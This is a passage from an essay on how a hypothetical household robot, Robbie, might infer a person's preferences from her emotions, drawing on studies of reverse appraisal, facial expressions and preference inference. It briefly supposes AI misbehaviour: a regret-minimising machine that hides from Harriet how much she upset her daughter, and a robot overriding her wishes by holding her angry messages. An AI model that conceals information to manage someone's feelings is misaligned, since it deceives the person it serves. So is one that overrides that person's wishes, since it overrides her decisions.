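In later experiments, the character caused the outcome herself. When she did something improbable given her beliefs and desires, people could still infer her desires correctly, but not her beliefs, even with both photographs. This suggests that people might also be able to infer what a caring parent who lashes out wants.

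Wu and colleagues also built a Bayesian model, using other participants' judgments of how plausible each belief, desire and expression was. Its predictions correlated with people's inferences at 0.95 or higher in each experiment. People therefore reason consistently about emotions, but the study could not test whether they are right about real faces, because Grace was fictional and the researchers designed her expressions to fit her desires.

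### Reading an opponent's aims

De Melo and colleagues studied the same kind of inference in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

Forty people played 25 rounds against a computer character called Ethan, who defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous choice. In one version, Ethan looked joyful when both players had cooperated and regretful when he had exploited the participant. In the other, the two expressions were swapped. People cooperated in 45 per cent of rounds with the first version and 24 per cent with the second. Both versions used the same expressions and strategy, so the difference came from which outcomes each expression followed.

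The next experiment compared faces with words. In it, 926 people imagined a round of the game and rated from 1 to 7 how likely Ethan was to cooperate next. Some saw his face, while others read a sentence giving the matching appraisal. The sentence for regret was "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it".

| Ethan's reaction | Nothing shown | Face | Words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
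| Joy after both cooperated | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Regret after both cooperated | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Regret after exploiting the participant | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Joy after exploiting the participant | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Words worked about as well as facial expressions. Joy at exploiting someone made no difference, perhaps because people had already inferred what Ethan wanted from his choice to defect.

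In a further experiment with 1,256 people, participants took Ethan's anger to mean that the outcome was bad for his goals and that he blamed them for it, as appraisal theory predicts. When they had just exploited him, his anger made them expect less cooperation, and their belief that he blamed them accounted for more of this effect than their belief that the outcome was bad for his goals.

Terada, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, turned this reasoning into a program that estimates how much a player cares about the other's winnings. They write the value of an outcome as:

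value = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other's payoff

Dividing by cos θ gives Russell's formula for Harriet and Alice, with the tangent of θ as the caring factor C. C is 0 at 0°, where a player cares only about herself, and 1 at 45°, where she cares equally about herself and the other player.

After each round, the program updates its estimate of θ from the player's choice and facial expression. For example, a player who cares about the other player's winnings is more likely to regret exploiting them. In one game, the program's initial estimate was 0° because the player had a bad reputation. After 20 rounds, its best estimate was 41°, a C of about 0.87.

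The researchers ran the program on games that 711 people had played against a scripted character. Its estimates of θ correlated with people's final ratings of the character's reputation at 0.36, and its predictions of cooperation correlated with what people expected at 0.42, so it accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in either. These figures measure only agreement with human observers, because the character, like Ethan, had no real preferences to discover.

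### Learning a task from people's faces

To test how accurately emotional reactions reveal what people want, researchers need participants whose wishes they already know. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave seventeen people a reason to want a simulated taxi to do well by tying their pay to its earnings. The participants watched the taxi drive around a grid. The taxi gained 6 for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers filmed the participants' faces but did not ask them to teach the taxi or react to it.

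Before training a program, the six researchers tried the task themselves. They watched the films alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and ranked the three kinds of object by how people reacted to them. On average they ordered about 60 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best scored 78 per cent and was the only one who clearly beat guessing.

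The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the reward from facial movements and head motion around the time of each event, without having to name an emotion. On films of the same people that were not used in training, it ranked the objects significantly better than chance. The researchers also tested it live with ten new people, with the taxi changing its driving in response to their faces. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi did better than one that drove at random. In seven, it ended up giving the highest probability to a ranking that led to the best driving.

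The network also transferred to a task in which a robot arm sorted cans for recycling. It used the pooled reactions of 14 people to rank eight recorded attempts, and its ranking agreed fairly well with the true one.

Of these experiments, this one is closest to what Robbie would have to do, and it shows that untaught reactions contain usable information about what people want. But the conditions were very favourable. Participants sat in an isolated room with nothing to react to except the machine. In Harriet's kitchen, a scowl might be about Robbie's cooking, Alice's homework or a message on her phone. Cui and colleagues say that a system for ordinary settings would need to work out which reactions concern the machine at all. The taxi task also had only three kinds of event to rank, and the researchers knew what everybody wanted because money was at stake, whereas nobody can give Robbie the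 correct answers for Harriet.

### How much does a scowl show?

The main objection to this is that faces are poor indicators of emotion. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on facial expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance, but not reliably enough for anyone to identify an emotion from a face.

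One analysis of 47 studies, with 3,599 participants in total, found that people made the expected face in only about 19 per cent of emotional episodes. Averages for particular emotions ranged from 15 to 25 per cent. Results outside the laboratory are similar. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won their matches, 8 produced the kind of smile that supposedly shows real happiness, and all 8 did so while interacting with other people.

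Robbie also needs to know how often people scowl when they are not angry, and most studies don't report this. Suppose angry people scowl 20 per cent of the time and others 10 per cent, perhaps because they are concentrating. Once Robbie sees Harriet's face, the earlier chances that she is angry change as follows.

| Situation | Before seeing her face | If she scowls | If she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
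| Alice has just provoked her | 50% | 67% | 47% |
| No known provocation | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Knowing about the provocation changes Robbie's estimate of anger far more than seeing the scowl does, and he learns almost nothing from the absence of a scowl. The estimate depends heavily on how often people scowl when they aren't angry, which is not reported. If that figure were only 1 per cent, a scowl after a provocation would raise the chance of anger to 95 per cent.

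Barrett and colleagues argue that the meaning of a facial movement depends heavily on context. Reverse appraisal can accommodate this because it always starts from an event as well as an emotion. For example, Ethan's identical faces had opposite effects when they followed different events. Words can also replace the face, as Ethan's written sentences did.

The reply is weaker when Robbie doesn't know what caused the emotion. *Deriving meaning from others' emotions* points out that most studies of what people infer from emotional expressions supply a clear cause, so they provide little evidence about cases where the cause is unknown. If Harriet comes home angry and says nothing, Robbie should not guess at a goal. He can wait until she mentions what happened, or ask.

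### One outburst, two possible goals

Even when Robbie is sure that Harriet is angry because Alice refused to do her homework, he may not know which goal the refusal has blocked. Harriet may want Alice to do well at school, or she may want Alice to obey her. If she would be angry at 80 per cent of Alice's refusals in either case, seeing her angry doesn't help Robbie tell which goal she has, even if he sees it on twenty more evenings.

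Robbie needs a situation where the two goals conflict. Suppose Harriet sends Alice to bed at nine and finds her still studying for a test at ten. Harriet would probably be angry if she wants obedience, but might be rather pleased if she wants Alice to do well. The next week, Alice forgets to enter a mathematics competition that nobody had told her to enter. The percentages below are invented, and Robbie starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely.

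| What Robbie sees | Chance if she wants Alice to do well | Chance if she wants obedience | Probability that she wants Alice to do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry about the refused homework | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Not angry about the late studying | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Upset about the missed competition | 60% | 10% | 94% |

Harriet's words might have settled the matter sooner. "You'll fail your exams" and "Do as you're told" suggest different goals, although people don't always say what they mean when they shout. Her behaviour once she is calm is also evidence. If she spends Saturday looking for a tutor, obedience is probably not all she wants.

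Harriet may want both, in which case Robbie has to estimate how much weight she gives each. The distinction would matter if he were choosing between a school that encourages pupils to argue and one that punishes them for it.

### Feigned, hidden and unfamiliar expressions

People can also show emotions they don't feel. De Melo and colleagues cite research finding that people tend to concede to angry opponents because they think those opponents have high aspirations, so negotiators have a reason to fake anger. A robot that made the same inference would reward anyone who pretended to be angry. Cui and colleagues warn that someone who knows a machine is adapting to her reactions may change them to manipulate it, which could harm others who share the machine, for example in a hospital.

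The program that estimates how much a player cares has this weakness. When the scripted character exploited people but displayed cooperative emotions, the program rated it as more caring than its choices alone would suggest. A designer could give expressions less weight by raising their likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1. An expression that multiplies the odds by 5 at full weight would multiply them by about 2.2 if w is 0.5, and have no effect if w is 0. Robbie could use a low w when a person stands to gain from how he reacts to her expression, and rely more on actions that require her to give something up.

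A deliberate expression need not be deceptive. If Harriet scowls at Robbie on purpose to make him stop vacuuming, she has told him what she wants, whether or not she is angry.

Hidden anger causes the opposite problem. Suppose Harriet conceals her anger 80 per cent of the time when guests are present. When Alice refuses to do her homework, the chance that Harriet shows anger falls from 50 to 10 per cent if she cares about the homework, and from 10 to 2 per cent if she doesn't. Staying calm in front of guests divides the odds that she cares by only 1.09, compared with 1.8 when the family is alone. An outburst still multiplies the odds by 5. Robbie should therefore learn very little from her calm when guests are present.

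A robot may misread people whose expressions differ from those its designers had in mind. Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret a wide-eyed, gasping face as threatening or angry, although Western researchers had proposed it as the expression of fear. A robot that interpreted the face as fear might approach to comfort someone who was warning it to keep away. When they wrote, Barrett and colleagues could find no study that had measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in remote, small-scale societies during emotional events.

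Differences within a culture are also large. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes research which found that actors portrayed the same emotion with a variety of facial expressions, and that similar expressions did not reliably convey the same emotion. Cui and colleagues expect a model trained on a particular person to work better than one model for everybody. Robbie lives with Harriet, so over several months he could learn how her face and voice change when Alice refuses to work, and check his interpretation against what Harriet says afterwards.

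## When is an emotional act a mistake at all?

In all his calculations, Robbie has assumed that Harriet's calm behaviour shows what she wants and that anger makes her act against it. He did not learn this by watching her. Without this assumption, he could explain the same slaps by supposing that Harriet is cruel but can act cruelly only when she is angry.

### Five explanations of the same slap

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour can rule out explanations like this. They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R represents what she wants, and the planner p turns those wants into acts. All her good sense, biases and lapses belong to the planner. A pair explains her behaviour if:

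p(R) = what she does in every situation

Suppose, as Christiano does, that the learner already knows what a person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to observe. Every possible reward function still fits her behaviour, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into that behaviour.

Suppose Harriet slaps Alice whenever she is furious and never otherwise. Here are five of the pairs that fit.

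| Harriet | What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Caring, but loses control | Never to slap Alice | Does what she wants when calm and the opposite when furious |
| Fully rational | To slap Alice when furious, and not otherwise | Always does what she wants |
| Perverse | To slap Alice when calm, and not when furious | Always does the opposite of what she wants |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |
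| Cruel, but inhibited | Always to slap Alice | Does the opposite of what she wants when calm, and what she wants when furious |

All five make the same predictions. The caring Harriet and the cruel, inhibited one have opposite wishes, but they also act on their wishes in opposite ways, so they behave identically. The cruel version isn't far-fetched, since people often say that someone shows her true self when she loses her temper.

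Noisy rationality allows the same reversal, because exp(β × value) doesn't change if both β and the value change sign. In the worked example, the caring Harriet has a β of 1, and slapping is worth −4 to her when calm and 0 when angry. A Harriet with a β of −1, who tends to pick the worse option, would slap Alice exactly as often as the caring Harriet does if slapping were worth +4 to her when calm and 0 when angry. Robbie never considered this second Harriet because he assumed that β was positive.

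Both Harriets give every observation the same likelihood, so by Bayes' rule Robbie's odds between them never change. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics, where being unsure between two theories that always make the same predictions does no harm, because either will do. But Robbie can't treat the two Harriets as interchangeable, because they want opposite kinds of help.

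Other ambiguities are easier to resolve. Rawat and Rust note that when researchers can take a person's goal as known, such as a server's wish to win the game, they can more easily infer her beliefs. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that a biased user of an AI system in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another, but an experimenter who controlled the environment might tell them apart. No experiment could separate the five Harriets, because a full list of what she would do in every situation already includes her response to the experiment.

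### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that predicts everything Harriet does is a million bits long. Every explanation has to generate the same behaviour, so none can be much shorter. Adding a few bits to say that she wants nothing turns the program into an explanation with an indifferent Harriet. A few bits can instead describe the rational Harriet, who gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and picks the highest reward. Adding two minus signs, one to the rewards and one to the rule for choosing between them, produces the perverse Harriet, who does the same things but picks the lowest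 reward.

The caring explanation probably takes many more bits to describe, because it has to specify which of Harriet's acts are mistakes and how serious each one is. If that needs another 10,000 bits, a preference for simplicity counts against it. The explanation in which Harriet is cruel but inhibited differs from the caring one by only two minus signs, so the two are about equally long.

The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the right explanation is longer than the extreme ones. One of their reasons is that it would have to account for details such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The mirror-image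 problem doesn't depend on that conjecture.

They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent Harriet among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated would exclude the extreme cases but allow mixtures of them, such as a Harriet who follows a routine at home and is perfectly rational everywhere else.

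### The assumption an emotion model leaves out

To pick out the caring Harriet, Robbie needs an assumption about what a person wants or which of her acts are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and Robbie can't get it from observation. Robbie could learn from an emotion model of the kind Russell sketches that anger adds 4 units to the appeal of a slap, but would need a further assumption to conclude that those 4 units don't reflect what Harriet wants.

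Hunger makes food more attractive, much as anger makes slapping more attractive. But we don't normally think Harriet's real preference about dinner is the one she has when she is full. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) treats hunger as one of the circumstances that determine what is good for a person, and mentions moods in the same way. A designer who wants Robbie to subtract the effect of anger but not that of hunger needs a test to distinguish them.

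### Does she regret it later?

If Harriet regrets the slap, she presumably did not want to slap Alice. The forum post *Normative assumptions* explores this idea with someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, and who says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the phone. If we assume such statements are accurate, she wanted the sword. She might still be irrational, since she may have meant to lie about it and failed. But this one normative assumption makes Occam's razor useful again, because if she also tries to get the sword whenever she can, the simplest remaining explanation is that she is rational and wants it.

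The post admits that the test depends on context, because people praise presents they dislike in order to spare a relative's feelings. A more serious problem for Robbie is that regret is itself an emotion. Suppose Harriet resigns because her manager has been taking the credit for her work. That night she lies awake worrying about the rent and wishes she hadn't resigned, but a month later she is glad she left. If Robbie had trusted her regret that night, he would have helped her withdraw her resignation.

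If he waited to see whether her regret outlasted her fear, he would be relying on what she thinks when she is calm, and the regret would add little to that.

The test also misses cruelty that a parent never regrets. And *Normative assumptions* warns that a machine that used only this test might try to minimise regret. Robbie could do that by making sure Harriet never finds out how much she upset Alice.

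### Does she endorse it when calm?

A robot can't always trust what people say they want when they are calm. If Harriet says on a quiet Sunday that she never wants to hit Alice, most people would believe her, even if she hits Alice on Tuesday. But most of the women who had decided against anaesthesia before childbirth changed their minds during labour, and a robot that held them to their earlier decision would make one of the worst errors it could make. Because of the hot–cold empathy gap, people may misjudge in advance what they will want.

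Bernheim and Rangel explain why Robbie can't settle the matter by asking the person. Suppose she chooses one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because she made it away from temptation. Others would trust the later one because people overthink a reward from a distance and appreciate it properly only when it is in front of them. If Robbie asks her beforehand which choice should count, her answer is also a choice made at a distance, so it can't show that distance improves her judgment. Asking her whether to trust that answer raises the same problem.

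Perhaps Robbie should trust whichever version of Harriet better understands what is at stake. A woman in labour knows how bad the pain is, while a furious parent may be paying little attention to how a slap will feel to her child. This rule gives a sensible answer in both cases, but it makes Robbie judge Harriet by how well she understands the stakes instead of how calm she is.

### Did she misunderstand her options?

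Bernheim and Rangel propose disregarding a choice if the person misunderstood her options, whether because she overlooked something, forgot it or predicted the consequences badly. They define a mistake as a choice of this kind that conflicts with what she chooses when she understands her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by traffic from the right. The visitors know which side British people drive on, and nobody would infer from their behaviour that they wanted to be hit.

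Evidence other than choices can help identify these cases. Suppose someone picks one option after hearing both described, but picks the other when part of the description is given in writing. If she had to read that part in a dark room, Bernheim and Rangel would trust the choice she made after hearing both descriptions.

Their test works well for a resignation in anger. If anger made Harriet underestimate the risk of months without work, and she would have stayed had she known the true risk, then resigning was a mistake. The test also doesn't count eating out of hunger as a mistake, because a hungry person usually knows what she is eating.

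This definition fails for the slap. Harriet may know exactly how much she will hurt Alice and how bad she will feel afterwards, and slap her anyway. If anger changed what she valued at that moment but not what she believed, she made no mistake by this definition. In a note, Bernheim and Rangel suggest also considering impairments that stop people from doing what they want. But to apply that to Harriet, Robbie would already have to know what she wanted.

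Looking inside Harriet's head might help, but an observer would first have to know which brain activity represented a wish to hurt Alice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who stays in the game. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably winning. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. In either case she acts rationally on what she believes, though the two aims are opposite. Someone who could read her reasoning would see whether she was relying on the cards or on her opponent's manner, but to read it from her brain, they would have to know which activity represented the cards.

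### What would other people conclude?

People often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, since behaviour alone could not have led them to the same answers. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give an obvious example: if someone is red in the face and shouting insults at you, she is probably angry with you, and that is not a good thing. They think a full list would be far too complicated to write by hand, but a learner could treat individual judgments as labelled examples. Robbie's designers might show people thousands of recorded outbursts and ask which ones were mistakes.

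The labels would depend on who supplied them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans more often explained behaviour by the person's character, while Indians more often explained the same behaviour by the circumstances. The first kind of explanation makes a slap look like cruelty, and the second makes it look like the result of a bad day. The same person's answers can also vary, because the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

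Unanimous labels can also be wrong. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan notes in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that the ancient Greeks disagreed about whether free men should ever get angry, but agreed that women and slaves should not. If Robbie had learned from their judgments, he would have treated everything Harriet did in anger as a mistake.

### When anger is the right response

Srinivasan argues that whether anger does any good is a separate question from whether it is apt, meaning a fitting response to what has happened. She begins with a 1965 debate in Cambridge, where the writer James Baldwin spoke about what America had done to its black citizens. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley, didn't deny the injustice but argued that black Americans would only harm themselves by dwelling on it. Srinivasan accepts for the sake of argument that anger usually makes things worse,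 but she denies that this shows people shouldn't feel it.

On her account, anger is apt only if it is about a genuine moral wrong, the angry person knows about the wrong, and her anger comes from that knowledge and is in proportion to the wrong. Harriet's anger at a manager who took credit for her work could meet all these conditions. Her anger at Alice for throwing an exercise book would not be apt if Alice threw it because she needed glasses. Lifelong fury over a white lie about somebody's cooking would be out of proportion.

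Suppose Harriet confronts her manager, knowing it will cost her a bonus. If Robbie considers only the consequences, he may well conclude that anger led her into a mistake. Srinivasan compares this reasoning to that of an unfaithful lover who tells his partner not to be angry because her anger will only make him cheat more. The lover has changed the subject from whether she has a reason to be angry to what her anger will lead to.

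She makes a similar complaint about bigots who put a woman's anger down to her character and so avoid asking whether she is right. Robbie's formula for anger, importance × expectation × blame, carries the same risk, because Robbie can use it to explain why Harriet is angry without asking whether her manager deserves the blame.

Not all philosophers accept this defence of anger. Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, agrees that appraising a wrong accurately is in some way rational, but argues that people should give up even fitting anger. Others, such as Martha Nussbaum, object that anger involves a wish for revenge. Srinivasan answers that someone betrayed by a friend may only want the friend to recognise the pain the betrayal caused.

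The best defence of an emotion model is that Robbie need not decide who is right about anger. Preferences in Russell's sense are about whole lives, and Harriet may prefer a life in which she stood up to her manager, even without the bonus. If she would do the same again when calm, knowing she would lose the bonus, Robbie should treat the confrontation as something she wanted. Most of the online players who refused an unfair offer still refused it a day later. Acts of love and gratitude, which Russell also regards as part of what people want, would usually pass the same test. If Harriet gives up her weekend to nurse a sick friend, she is unlikely to think on Monday that affection clouded her judgment.

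This reply doesn't cover every case. A woman who has heard all her life that her anger is improper may disown it as soon as she calms down, even if it was justified. Robbie would then record her complaint as a mistake and discourage her from complaining again.

### Is there a rational Harriet inside?

When Robbie subtracts the effect of anger from Harriet's behaviour, he assumes that what is left is her real preference, which was −2 in the shouting example. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) question this kind of calculation in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticise economists who treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and then try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this implicitly treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

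If no such agent exists, the −2 may not describe anything in Harriet. She might have one set of inclinations when calm and another when angry, with neither set more truly hers. Someone who accepts the criticism might want Robbie to help Harriet choose, perhaps by suggesting she leave the room for five minutes, but not to act on a choice he has reconstructed for her.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the practice by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Looking for the results of perfect reasoning does suggest a perfect reasoner within the person. But Robbie could notice that Harriet's wish to be a gentle parent conflicts with her urge to slap Alice, and ask what she would prefer if her attitudes were consistent, without supposing that a wiser Harriet within her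 already knew the answer.

This seems a good answer to the objection about inner agents, but it doesn't settle what Harriet wants. She could become consistent by giving up either the slapping or the wish to be gentle. Most people would choose for her without hesitation, and in doing so they would supply the normative assumption that consistency alone doesn't provide.

### Are preferences the right target?

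Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more general objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, sometimes have values they can't measure on a single scale, and want different things in different contexts. It is then unclear what it would mean for a machine to match a person's preferences. They propose that a machine should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on. A general assistant, on their view, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

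*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives even less support to preference inference. It describes people as completing patterns from memory, social context and their sense of who they are, and producing preferences as they go. It criticises inverse reinforcement learning for assuming a fixed reward function. The paper claims that its theory is simpler than theories of rational choice because it needs no separate account of what people are trying to maximise. In that respect the theory resembles the explanation in which Harriet wants nothing and follows a routine, except that she can form preferences on each occasion.

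Standards for Robbie's role could include a rule against helping anyone to hurt a child, which would protect Alice whether or not Harriet's slap was a mistake. Alice would also count as someone with a stake in the standards, whereas in preference inference she matters only if Harriet cares about her or Robbie serves her too.

Russell's side can reply that a good assistant still has to know what people want. If Harriet dictates a furious letter of resignation, Robbie's role presumably requires him to respect her wishes, so he still has to ask whether the letter expresses them. The people who write the standards could require assistants to hold angry letters overnight. That rule would contain a normative assumption about anger, but at least they would have adopted it openly. Role standards can therefore limit what Robbie does with his inferences about what people want, but he still has to make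 those inferences.

### Can the worst errors be named anyway?

Robbie needs some normative assumptions, because an inference can have the wrong sign only if there is a right sign. He needs at least enough to exclude the cruel, inhibited Harriet. The tests sometimes agree, so he doesn't always have to choose between them. The table shows how they might apply to four acts.

| What Harriet does | Regrets it later | Rejects it when calm | Misjudged her options | Others call it a mistake |
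|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaps Alice during a quarrel | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Resigns in the false belief that jobs are plentiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Angrily confronts a manager who cheated her | At first | Unsure | No | They disagree |
| Slaps Alice as a punishment she believes in | No | No | No | They disagree |

The resignation is a mistake under all four tests, so Robbie can treat it as one without knowing which test is correct. The tests give different results for the slap during a quarrel, because Harriet knew what she was doing. But even the test based on understanding doesn't imply that she wants to hurt Alice, since she chooses differently when calm. Bernheim and Rangel also show how much Robbie can learn without resolving conflicts between her choices. In their framework, one option is unambiguously better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when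 the first is available. Harriet sometimes slaps Alice and sometimes doesn't, so this rule doesn't settle which is better for her. But if she has always filled in Alice's school forms, however angry she was, Robbie can conclude that she wants them filled in. That would be enough to stop him from letting Alice's scholarship deadline pass. The rule does assume that what a person always chooses is good for her, but this is a much weaker assumption than one about whether choices made in anger count.

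Where the tests disagree, Robbie can look for an action that does little harm whichever is right. Suppose that sending Harriet's resignation letter tonight would cost her 20 units if it is a mistake, and that holding it until tomorrow would cost her 1 unit if it isn't. Waiting is better if:

20 × probability of a mistake > 1 × probability that she means it

Robbie should wait unless he is about 95 per cent sure or more that Harriet means it, and people with very different views about anger could accept this rule.

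Waiting isn't always neutral, however. If Harriet's manager is presenting her work as his own this afternoon, a complaint that Robbie holds until tomorrow may come too late. A robot that delayed every angry message and no calm ones would in practice always favour what Harriet wants when she is calm.

If Harriet calmly believes in the slap, however, Robbie would be right to infer that she wants to punish Alice this way, so there is no misreading for an emotion model to prevent. Protection for Alice would have to come from the weight Robbie gives to Alice's interests, or from rules about what a household robot may help with.

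## Where would a machine get its model of emotion?

Robbie can use people's judgments to learn which angry acts count as mistakes, but he also needs to know what sets Harriet's anger off, how long it lasts and how much it changes what she does. The figures for Harriet so far are made up. A real machine could get such figures from rules written by a psychologist or programmer, or from records of how people behave. It could also start from a language model trained on many descriptions of angry people.

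### Writing the rules by hand

Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, turned appraisal theory into a working program. A programmer gives EMA a list of facts about a situation, how much the person wants each one to be true or false, and the actions that could change them. EMA then appraises each fact on eight variables:

- whether it matters to anyone
- whose point of view is being considered
- how desirable it is
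- how likely it is
- whether any known action could have brought it about
- who deserves the credit or blame
- whether the person can change it
- whether anyone or anything else can change it

Simple rules turn the results into seven emotions.

| Appraisal | Emotion |
|---|---|
| No known action could have caused it | Surprise |
| Good, but not certain | Hope |
| Good and certain | Joy |
| Bad, but not certain | Fear |
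| Bad and certain | Sadness |
| Bad and someone else's doing, and the person has some control over it | Anger |
| Bad for someone else, and the person's own doing | Guilt |

EMA also adds up the current emotions of each kind into a mood, which strengthens new emotions of that kind. Suppose Harriet comes home with an angry mood of 0.4, and Alice's refusal to do her homework would normally cause anger of 0.3. EMA would raise the new anger to 0.7. A robot with this rule would predict that Harriet will take some of her anger about work out on Alice.

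The strongest recent emotion determines how the person copes. She may make a plan, run away, shift the blame or indulge in wishful thinking. She may also come to care less about a goal she thinks she cannot reach. This last response matters for preference inference because it changes the preference itself. If Harriet misses a promotion and says an hour later that she never really wanted it, Robbie should wait before believing her.

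Marsella and Gratch demonstrated EMA on 2.6 seconds of video. They had been filming two actors when a pigeon flew in through the window. One actor looked surprised, then frightened, and raised an umbrella as if to hit the bird. A moment later she moved forward to help it. To reproduce this, they wrote eight facts, such as whether the umbrella was raised, and seven actions, with timings in milliseconds. They also had to add a special rule for inferring that the bird might attack, because EMA could not work out the bird's intentions.

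EMA produced surprise, then fear, and then anger once the actor had backed away far enough to use the umbrella. But when the pigeon got caught in the other actor's hair, EMA predicted more anger, while the real actor seemed concerned for the bird. The researchers suggest adding rules for emotions felt on someone else's behalf. They also admit that they could choose the timings freely, so the fit to one short clip is weak evidence. Earlier studies provided better support, because EMA's predictions agreed well with people's responses to artificial situations.

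A programmer would have to do similar work for every kind of scene in Harriet's kitchen. *Formalizing Cognitive Appraisal* says that psychologists' models of the appraisal process are seldom detailed enough to program directly, so programmers fill the gaps, and their choices can matter. In 2009, for example, EMA could register surprise at an event that nobody had thought about, but not at the failure of a definite expectation, as in the unexpected defeats in the football study.

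Hand-written rules are at least easy to inspect. If Robbie misjudges Harriet, his designers can find the rule responsible and change it. But EMA works out a person's emotions and actions from her preferences, while Robbie has to infer Harriet's preferences from what she does. He would have to run EMA for each set of preferences she might have, and it would need to give the probability of each act rather than a single response.

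### Learning people's biases from what they do

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid writing such rules. Their learner contains a planner, a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts how a person will move. If the learner is given the person's rewards, it can adjust the planner until the predicted moves match the real ones. It can adjust the rewards instead if it already has a good planner.

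When it knows neither, it faces the same problem as Robbie with the five Harriets, because many combinations of planner and rewards fit the same behaviour. The researchers therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They combined this with one of two further assumptions, and built a version of the learner for each:

- **Some goals are known.** The learner studied 7,000 tasks in which it knew the rewards, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others.
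- **People are nearly rational.** The learner first trained its planner to imitate a perfectly rational agent. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 tasks with unknown rewards.

Each task was a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. The people were simulated. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, open to temptation, or overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Half the types also made random errors. The researchers measured what share of the maximum possible reward a machine would collect if it acted on the inferred preferences.

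| What the learner assumed | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| People are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Some goals are known | 89.5% |
| People are nearly rational | 86.4% |

Both versions that learned the planner did better on average than those with a fixed assumption. However, the neural network was only a rough planner. For perfectly rational people, a learner with an exact formula for rational planning got 98 per cent of the possible reward, while the learners that used the network got about 87 per cent. The learner with the exact formula got only 9 per cent for people who were noisily rational, because the formula did not fit them. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, machines will need to combine learning from data with knowledge of human biases.

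When people were perfectly rational, leaving out the learner's initial training on a rational agent made it better at predicting their moves but much worse at inferring what they wanted. It predicted 72 per cent of moves in new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the version that had the training. But a machine acting on its inferred rewards would have collected only 2.6 per cent of the possible reward, compared with 88.5 per cent for the trained version.

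Anger breaks the assumption that a person plans the same way in similar situations, since Harriet behaves differently when she is angry, even in the same kitchen with the same child. A designer could model the angry Harriet with a separate planner, but fitting it would require data. If Harriet lost her temper once a day, Robbie would take 19 years to observe 7,000 examples, so he would have to pool records from many people and then adjust for Harriet. He would also need some cases where he already knew what a furious person wanted.

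*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related approach to language models instead of people. The researchers told the models what priorities to have, then estimated their preferences and decision errors from their choices. Accounting for both preferences and errors improved predictions of held-out choices. The estimates matched the models' broad priorities better than the exact weights, though the models may not have followed their instructions exactly. A similar study of people would be harder because researchers can't assign them preferences.

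### Can language models recognise emotions?

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and it can do this better if it tracks how people feel. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. So the model can learn a good deal about emotion without anyone writing rules for it.

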